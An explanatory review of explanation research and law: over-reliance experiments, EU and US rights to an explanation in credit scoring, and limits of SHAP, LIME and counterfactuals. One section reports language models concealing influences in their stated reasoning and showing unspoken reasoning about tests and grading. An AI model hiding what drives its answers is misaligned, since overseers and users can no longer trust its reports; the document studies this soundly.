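Explanations have reduced over-reliance when they gave users a quick way to check the model's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

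They tested this with mazes that had four exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Half of the 340 participants in the first experiment also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The highlighted path did not affect over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves. In 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the recommended exit. They were also more accurate overall, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The researchers had expected a benefit in the 25-by-25 mazes too, but did not find one.

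In further experiments, explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more. For example, a line drawn on the maze is quicker to check than a path written out as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for being right. Experiments with small payments may therefore exaggerate how readily people follow bad advice when mistakes have serious consequences.

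The maze is an unusually favourable case because users can see that a path is wrong when it crosses a wall. A heat map over a lung gives a doctor no similar way to spot a wrong diagnosis. Even if the map is correct and completely faithful, the doctor still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

Fok and Weld argue that the main condition for a useful explanation is that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They collected 29 tests from earlier studies and classified the explanations by whether they met this condition. In the five tests where they did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, explanations produced no clear gain of this kind. People with the AI outperformed both in three of those tests, but they also did so without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so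 their theory still needs to be tested by predicting results in advance.

The same kind of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer to one question but not to another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights several words of praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end negatively. Fok and Weld also expect that showing a path to one of three exits would not help people judge whether it was the nearest exit, while showing the shortest path to each of the three would.

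For a single decision, they therefore consider faithfulness less important than whether the user can check the answer. A mathematician may find a result by intuition and prove it afterwards. The proof does not describe how the mathematician found the result, but it lets a reader confirm that the result is true. Many decisions allow no such proof. When a model predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next two years, for example, nothing it displays can confirm the prediction at the time.

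Designers can also force people to think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how much users trust them.

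### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers or give reasons afterwards. This text is easy to read, but the model produces it the same way as any other text, so the stated reasons may not match what produced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons reflect what led to its answer by changing something in the prompt that ought not to matter. If the answer changes, they check whether the stated reasons mention the change. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it 39 per cent of the time.

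An omitted hint shows that the reasoning is incomplete, but not that every step in it is false. Written reasoning can also be revealing. For example, o3-mini sometimes wrote about a "bad boy persona" after OpenAI had rewarded it for incorrect answers. When a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, those steps are more likely to matter to the answer.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models still leave important considerations unstated. For example, Anthropic's researchers examined the activations of Claude models and found signs of unspoken reasoning about tests and grading.

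An ordinary user cannot run these tests and sees only a fluent explanation. Suppose a language model had the bias that Jabbour and colleagues gave their pneumonia model. A heat map would at least have highlighted the bones, but a written explanation could cite cloudiness in the lower left lung without mentioning the patient's age, and a doctor would find nothing odd in it.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which explanations in ordinary language increased over-reliance, because people believed plausible reasons without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes that an AI should offer supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to stop people from dismissing good advice without persuading those who already trust the AI too much. This requires a way to estimate the user's trust at each moment.

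Giving users the underlying evidence might be better, since they could check the answer against it whether or not the stated reasons were faithful. But this helps only if they look at the evidence. In an experiment on AI fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence slightly less often (−0.29). Trust accounted for only 7 to 8 per cent of the variation in use, and the correlations don't show whether trust or use came first. One participant's account suggests that distrust came first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If that is typical, the users who trust an AI most, and so most need to check its evidence, are the least likely to do so.

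## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

A doctor can overrule a model's suggestion, but a loan applicant usually cannot overrule a model's assessment of her, and may not even know that a model was involved. She can, however, demand an explanation from the organisation that made the decision. Accountability is the duty to justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A bank that describes its scoring model on its website is being open, but it is accountable only if somebody can act on an unsatisfactory answer, for example by ordering the bank to decide again or by fining it.

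Organisations owe this justification to the people affected and to supervisors, such as data protection authorities and banking regulators. An affected person needs grounds for contesting a particular decision, so she has to know which facts about her influenced it and whether they were accurate. A supervisor needs evidence about the whole system, including its training data, its tests and its error rates for different groups.

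Suppose a lender's model refuses people from one district twice as often as people elsewhere with the same finances. The lender could accurately tell a refused applicant from that district that her debts were too high for her income, and she would still have no way of knowing about the disparity. A supervisor with the overall figures could discover it, but might never notice that another applicant's file contained a stranger's debts.

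### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, known in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what European law requires a company to explain in such a case.

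CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people who are subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK that information. The company had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from having to disclose more.

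In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused CK's request to enforce it. The city considered that the company had told her enough, although the company had given her no more information since the decision. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court had to decide exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must disclose.

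That court appointed an expert, who listed four items:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. There was good reason for suspicion, because the information CK received showed a very good credit standing, while she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

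In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller, the organisation responsible for processing the data, must explain concisely and in plain language the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The judges derived this mainly from the right's purpose, which is to help people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, as Article 22(3) of the GDPR allows. People cannot do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

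For the same reason, handing over the algorithm is not enough. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. CK could easily miss the one entry CK might want to dispute in a formula with hundreds of terms. A controller must still explain its decisions when the calculation is complex, so a company cannot avoid this duty by choosing a model that is hard to explain.

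The judges did not adopt the expert's list, but suggested that the Viennese court could find it enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. For example, if she learned that she would have passed with two more years at the same address, she could check the address history or argue that moving house has little to do with paying bills. This was a suggestion for cases like hers, not a general rule. A controller must also make clear which personal data it used, which a single counterfactual may not reveal.

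The explanation must match the assessment the company actually made. If that assessment differed from the favourable one the company had described to CK, the company has to explain the difference. To check whether the underlying data were correct, CK can use a separate right under the GDPR to see the personal data an organisation holds about her.

An Austrian statute excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which the expert's list of comparable scores might have contained. An authority may therefore examine a formula that CK never sees. The GDPR lets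 authorities obtain all the information they need for their work and binds their staff to secrecy.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU interprets EU law, but the Viennese court must decide the dispute. The interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

### When one company computes the score and another decides

The right that CK used covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, the CJEU had already rejected the argument that a credit agency only calculates a score while the lender or phone company makes the decision. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer whose credit application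 had failed because of a SCHUFA score wanted to know the logic behind the score and to have the data erased.

In a passage that the law firm Michalsons quotes, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties in Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. Otherwise the agency could deny making a decision, while the lender could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

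Even after the ruling, an applicant may have no right to an explanation under this part of the GDPR if a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several, because the lender may then not be drawing strongly on it. How much the officer influences the decision should matter more than whether one is involved, but an applicant can hardly judge that influence from outside.

### The new rules on consumer credit

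A new law closes this gap for most consumer loans. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers credit of up to €100,000, including small loans and "buy now, pay later" schemes. Its Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer*, requires lenders to assess, before lending, whether a consumer is likely to repay. Article 18(8) applies whenever this assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The processing doesn't have to be the sole basis of the decision, so a lender cannot avoid Article 18(8) by having an employee approve each result.

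The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention. This entitles her to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also express her own point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The directive's preamble adds that the explanation should include the main variables and that a review need not end with a loan. The preamble guides interpretation, but Article 18(8) itself does not mention variables.

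The lender must inform consumers of this right. Under Article 18(9), it must also tell a rejected applicant about the rejection without delay. If it used automated processing, it must say so and explain how to contest the decision. The applicant receives this notice without asking but has to request the explanation. The article sets no deadline for providing one.

The same article bars lenders from using health data, other sensitive categories of data, and information from social networks. An explanation that listed any of these would be evidence that the lender had broken the law, even if it described the model accurately.

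Member states had to adopt the necessary national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reports. At the start of October 2026, the European Commission gave 16 late states, including Portugal, two months to act, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). Austria's new consumer credit act took effect on 20 November, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) by Handelsverband, the country's retail association. The delays matter because a directive generally cannot bind a private lender until a national law puts it into effect.

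CK would probably gain nothing from the directive, because a contract for a continuing service that the customer pays for in instalments does not count as credit. Someone refused an ordinary phone contract therefore still depends on the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which is not limited to credit. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the official text as amended in July 2026. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and law enforcement. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

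The person affected by the decision can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not on the company that developed it. As with the consumer credit rules, the duty applies even if a human made the final decision. An employer who rejects a candidate after reading an AI system's assessment would have to explain what part the assessment played.

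Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. The overlap between this right and the other two is the main source of disagreement about credit scoring.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation using the AI system |
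| To whom | The person whose data it processed | The consumer applying for credit | The person affected |
| Which decisions | Solely automated, with significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, with significant effects |
| What | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
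| When | On request, since May 2018 | On request, from 20 November 2026 | On request, but the start date is unclear |

### Whether Article 86 covers credit scoring

Credit scoring falls within Article 86 because Annex III includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, as the National Law Review notes. However, the fallback clause means that not every refused borrower can rely on Article 86. It adds little for an ordinary consumer loan, because Article 18(8) already provides an explanation of the assessment and its effect on the decision. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, similarly argues that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

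Article 86 can still apply to credit, because the clause excludes it only "to the extent" that another EU law provides the same right. The new directive does not cover loans secured on property, such as mortgages, or business loans to self-employed people. If a loan officer considers an AI system's score for one of these loans without relying heavily on it, the GDPR right may not apply either. Article 86 would then be the only one of the three that obliges the lender to explain.

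The case is harder when a lender relies heavily on an agency's score to decide on a mortgage. The SCHUFA ruling gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the score from the agency. That explanation would not cover the lender's own reasons, which may also include income, savings and the value of the house. On a natural reading of "to the extent", Article 86 would still cover those reasons, but the wording does not settle this.

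The start date is less certain than the scope. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian guide for consumers, gives it as 2 August 2026, which was correct at the time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the AI Act. It postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but left the general start date of 2 August 2026 in place, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms.

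The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so by the wording of the timetable, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation depends on the system being "high-risk", and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that no system listed in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027. A person seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to that list, which already exists.

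The lender can also argue that the Act does not apply to its existing system. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III starts to apply only if their design changes significantly after that date. If that date is 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, every scoring system that private lenders use today is exempt and could remain so for years after 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

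Article 86 therefore covers some credit decisions in principle, but a borrower cannot rely on it in December 2026. A consumer who is refused credit has a much stronger claim under Article 18(8), if her country has put it into law, or under the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated.

### What European supervisors can demand

Supervisors can act without a complaint and can seek more than an explanation of one case. Besides their powers under the GDPR, they can use lenders' records. Article 18(4) of the credit directive requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and the information they used. These records would let a supervisor compare many decisions, which no individual applicant could do.

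The amended AI Act gives the strongest powers to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems directly. Under the rules that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, the AI Office can:

- order companies to give it access to their AI systems and to explain them
- order them to keep relevant data and documents
- inspect their premises, question staff and record the answers
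- appoint independent experts and auditors

A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. The AI Office can also enforce its decisions by imposing payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. These powers do not cover every lender's scoring model, because national authorities supervise most of the systems in Annex III.

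Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation about AI systems through the national market surveillance authority. There may be little to obtain for now, because the duties to prepare technical documentation, keep logs and make a system's output interpretable for the organisations using it have been postponed to December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

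American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give the specific reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This applies whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network made the decision, so there is no dispute over whether the process was automated enough for the rule to apply.

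Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for rejecting an applicant must be the principal ones. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the required score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, even if it is unclear how those factors relate to creditworthiness. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

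Unlike the CJEU, American law does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can be enough for the lender to cite "length of residence", without saying that the period was too short or that two more years would have changed the result. But the American duty is easier to enforce in routine cases, because it has a deadline and a standard form.

If the lender used a credit score from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The applicant therefore learns about both the score and the decision from the lender, while a European applicant may have to ask two companies.

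The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In May 2022, it stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In September 2023, it warned lenders against simply picking the closest reason from the bureau's sample form. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of what she had bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

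These circulars are interpretations, and the bureau can withdraw them without changing the law. The binding duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for complex models. If the bureau withdrew a circular, enforcement might become less likely, but lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons.

### Model risk at American and Canadian banks

Banking supervisors need to know whether a model works, and a notice to one applicant doesn't show that. American supervisors have approached the question through model risk, the possibility of losses or other harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, established this approach in joint guidance in April 2011.

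Under the guidance, banks were expected to keep an inventory of their models and to have each model critically examined by people who had not built it and who had the competence and authority to object. These reviewers assessed whether the model's design and assumptions made sense, monitored whether it continued to work as intended, and compared its predictions with what later happened. The results went to the bank's management and board, and supervisors could inspect them, but customers had no right to see them.

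This is guidance rather than a regulation, so supervisors can adjust it without new legislation. In October 2025, for example, the OCC told banks with up to $30 billion in assets that they did not have to validate every model each year and could scale validation to their size and risks.

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes a similar approach in Guideline E-23. The final version was published in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks and explicitly covers models that use AI. Institutions must identify their models, rate the risk of each and manage it from design to retirement, with more demanding reviews for riskier models. An insurer that cannot explain how a pricing model works would have to justify to the supervisor why it is safe to use, but the guideline does not give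 customers a right to an explanation when they receive a high quote.

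## Whether attribution scores can satisfy regulators

A law can require a lender to give its main reasons for refusing a loan without specifying how to find them. If a machine-learning model made the decision, the lender could rank the model's features with SHAP or another attribution method and give the top ones as its reasons. But the ranking depends on choices the lender has to make, even when the model is very simple.

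Suppose a lender scores every applicant with the formula

$$\text{score}=2\times\text{income in thousands}-20\times\text{missed payments}$$

and lends to anyone who reaches 50. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and two missed payments scores 60 − 40 = 20, so the lender refuses her. To divide the shortfall between the two features, an attribution method needs somebody to compare her with. Because the formula only adds up two terms, the Shapley value of each feature is simply the number of points she loses on it in that comparison.

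| Compared with | Income | Missed payments | Score | Her loss from income | Her loss from missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical accepted applicant | 55,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| An applicant who was just accepted | 35,000 | 1 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

Her main problem is her income if she is compared with a typical accepted applicant, but her missed payments if she is compared with someone who only just reached the threshold of 50. The two answers differ because "why did the lender refuse her?" can mean why she did worse than most borrowers or why she fell short of 50. An unfaithful method or an opaque model can't explain the difference, since both calculations are exact and anyone can read the formula.

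Counterfactual explanations need no comparison person, but the lender still has to choose which one to give. The applicant would have scored exactly 50 with an income of 45,000, or 60 with no missed payments. Both statements are true, but they could lead her to do very different things. If the missed payments belonged to a stranger with a similar name, only the statement about payments would prompt her to check the record.

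### Choosing the reference point

The official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule on credit refusals, gives two example methods for finding the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people at or slightly above the passing score or for all applicants. It may also use other methods. The two example methods can also give different main reasons. If the average applicant has an income of 45,000 and one missed payment, the refused applicant loses 30 points on income and 20 on missed payments, so income is again the main reason.

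Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the reference point should be close to the approval threshold. A refusal notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of accepting her, and to show her where she fell short. A comparison with a much stronger applicant includes differences she did not need to make up. They add that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on complex models in 2025, but that this did not change the lender's duty to explain a refusal.

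Their case study is a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It has three steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved reference profile and use Shapley values to divide the difference between its score and the applicant's among the factors.
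3. List the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for refusal.

The procedure works with many reference profiles, including the point on the decision boundary closest to the applicant. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues advise against such distant comparisons.

Using a reference point near the threshold narrows the choice but still leaves several options. In the loan example, people with incomes of 45,000 and two missed payments, 35,000 and one, or 25,000 and none all score exactly 50. The refused applicant loses all 30 points on income when compared with the person earning 45,000. She loses 40 on missed payments and gains 10 on income when compared with the person earning 25,000. Averaging over the real applicants near the threshold, as the commentary suggests, would give a single answer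 for a given set of data, and a supervisor could require every lender to calculate it the same way.

### Conflicting tests of faithfulness

Fixing the reference point is enough for the simple formula, but complex models also combine features, which makes it less clear what an accurate list of reasons would be. Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness, including three well-known ones. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens without the features named in the explanation. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds up when only those features remain. Infidelity measures how badly the attribution scores predict changes in the output when the input changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

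Suppose the applicant tries another lender, which deducts 30 points for a low income and a total of 40 for missed payments, an overdrawn account or both. She has all three problems, so she loses 70 points. As a reason, low income scores higher than missed payments on comprehensiveness, because she would regain 30 points by correcting it. She would regain nothing by correcting the missed payments alone, since she would still lose 40 points for the overdraft. Missed payments score higher on sufficiency, because she would lose 40 points for missed payments alone and only 30 for a low income alone.

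Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim about the model, and a bare list of features does not establish what that claim is. They propose inferring the claim from the explanation's purpose, although for refusal notices the purpose only partly determines it.

In one example, a notice to a credit applicant has room for two reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so the notice lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the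 listed factors. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one separately would solve this problem, but it would fail for the lender that makes a single 40-point deduction for missed payments, an overdraft or both. If an applicant has both, correcting only one would not change the score, so the ranking would assign no effect to either. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how a notice should treat joint effects.

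### Reasons that change when the calculation is repeated

Banks retrain their models regularly, and the reasons given for their decisions can change even if the new model is no better or worse. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models to predict which of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan would default. They used the same settings each time but different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. The models were almost equally good, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

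Lin and Wang ranked 79 features in each of the 100 models by the total size of their SHAP values over all customers. The ranks of the most and least important features hardly changed between models. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, and one feature came last in all 100. Rankings in the middle were much less stable. A feature that recorded whether the customer was using revolving credit in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings on which 1 is perfect, was still 0.9775, so overall agreement can be high even when the ranks of individual features vary widely.

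These rankings were for the whole set of customers, and the study does not show how often an individual's main reasons would change. Some of the changes in ranking may accurately reflect the models, because a retrained model can rely less on revolving credit. Even then, a customer's reasons for refusal could depend on a random seed. Lin and Wang advise lenders to examine unstable features more closely before citing them in a refusal notice. Their results come from one data set and one type of model.

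The reasons LIME gives for a decision can change even if the model stays the same, because LIME alters the input at random. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several artificial cases and found that it could select different features from one run to the next. It also tended to pick features that mattered across the whole data set over those that decided the particular case. In one case, sampling ten times closer to the input recovered the right features. On a model that imitated the COMPAS risk score, by contrast, repeated runs consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. A lender could make LIME repeatable by fixing the random seed, but that would only repeat the first run's answer.

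### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

When attributions conflict, a developer can investigate, but a lender can send the applicant whichever attribution suits it best. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues from this problem that post hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's aims. Most people who demand an explanation by law have interests opposed to those of the organisation that provides it. The organisation chooses the method and its settings, and several explanations of one decision can be defensible, with no agreed correct one to expose a self-serving choice.

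The lender in the example could exploit this without making a false statement. If it suspected errors in its payment records, it could compare applicants with typical borrowers and report that income was the main reason. Researchers have also shown that organisations can make a biased model produce explanations that don't reveal its bias.

A law that prescribed the method, settings and reference point would remove much of this freedom. Somebody would still need access to the model to check that the lender had followed the rules. A supervisor with that access, unlike the applicant, can calculate attributions independently and test the model directly, so it has less need of the lender's explanation.

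Honesty would not solve every problem either. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine what a person can logically conclude from an explanation. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that the lender might be using, $f$ the one it does use and $x_0$ the applicant. Her prediction and her explanation $\mathcal E$ narrow the possibilities to

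$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it restricts how the model could treat other cases. More exactly, there must be some chance that, on a random sample of cases, the models in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ can produce fewer combinations of decisions than those in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep, and that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function.

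If 45,000 is enough under the simple formula, so is 46,000, as the refused applicant would naturally assume. But a lender using an arbitrarily complex model might accept her at 45,000 and refuse her at 46,000.

The same methods become informative once the model is known to be simple or smooth enough. Suppose the lender guarantees that a change of 1,000 in income never moves the score by more than 2 points, and tells the applicant that she would have scored 60 with an income of 50,000. She then knows that she would score at least 50 with any income from 45,000 to 55,000, if nothing else changes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes adding such guarantees to explanations, as plain-language statements of what the reader can and cannot conclude. It develops one card for counterfactuals in loan decisions and another for SHAP in medical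 diagnosis. The lender has to establish the guarantee first, which may be difficult for a complicated model.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for a challenge

The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that a counterfactual may be a sufficient explanation in some cases. But a counterfactual is more useful for planning the next application than for disputing the last one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates these two aims. Advice about what to change, which researchers call recourse, assumes that the decision was correct. An applicant who contests a refusal believes that it was wrong and that she would have repaid the loan.

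Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that advising people and helping them contest a decision usually require different counterfactuals. Advice has to concern something a person can change, such as work experience, while a complaint about discrimination has to concern something that should not have counted, such as race, which the person usually cannot change. A rejected job applicant might have succeeded with another year of experience, and also if he had been white. If the employer mentions only the experience, its explanation is true but omits his grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote would let him rely on the counterfactual about race even if an extra year of experience is the smaller change by the method's measure.

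The number of checks needed to find every such ground grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With one alternative for each characteristic, two characteristics therefore require three checks, and five require 31.

A person may also fail to recognise a useful counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine a medical model that rates a vegan at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that it would rate his risk as low if he ate meat. The rating presumably reflects the lower iron content of vegan diets. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. He can object only if he understands the connection between his diet, iron and the rating.

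Some grounds for challenging a decision lie outside the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* lists as one such ground evidence that the decision-maker neglected and that would have overturned the decision. If the refused applicant has large savings, no attribution or counterfactual based on the lender's formula can reveal this, because the formula does not include savings. Errors in the data are easier to deal with. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm that they are correct, because a counterfactual exposes an error only by luck.

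For the remaining cases, they propose letting people ask the model several counterfactual questions of their own. The applicant could ask what would have happened with no missed payments, at a different address or at a different age. This would limit the lender's power to select the answers. A case worker who knows the law and the model could help her choose the questions, and the answers would only have to show a serious possibility of error to trigger a review.

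The number of questions would have to be limited, because the answers can reveal private information or the model itself. In the loan example, if the lender returned a score each time, anyone who knew the formula was a weighted sum could work it out from the applicant's own score and two further answers. Case workers also cost money. Huang and Grote accept these drawbacks but doubt that counterfactuals would be enough without such support.

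### Justifying the decision instead

Górski would change what the lender has to explain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they formally satisfy the law but give consumers nothing to act on. In Górski's earlier studies, lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP, which highlighted the influential words in a passage of text. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

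The proposal draws on a philosophical distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to give reasons that others can examine, but isn't expected to describe the brain activity or stray thoughts that came before the judgment. A judge who relies on an expert witness still has to justify the judgment and cannot just say that the expert decided. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score.

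A justification would be much more useful to the refused applicant than an attribution score such as "income: −50". It would set out the income and missed payments on file, the lending policy that treats them as signs of risk, and why the policy is relevant to her ability to repay. She could then dispute the facts, the policy or the way the lender applied it.

Justifications are risky because a good one need not describe what happened. If the model had refused her mainly because of her postcode, the lender could still write a persuasive letter about missed payments. Both European and American law require an account of what the lender actually did, so a justification cannot replace a faithful explanation. Górski's paper defends a broad right that includes both, so its position is less radical than its title suggests. Górski also proposes that language models could draft the justifications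 from the case file and the technical explanation. These drafts would need checking against formal rules, because language models sometimes invent facts.

*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic and describes rights to an explanation as a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. If so, better wording would not be enough.

### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

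Other researchers have tried to make existing methods fit the law. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanations from European law. In 2026, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber published a systematic review of research that connects the law with explainable AI.

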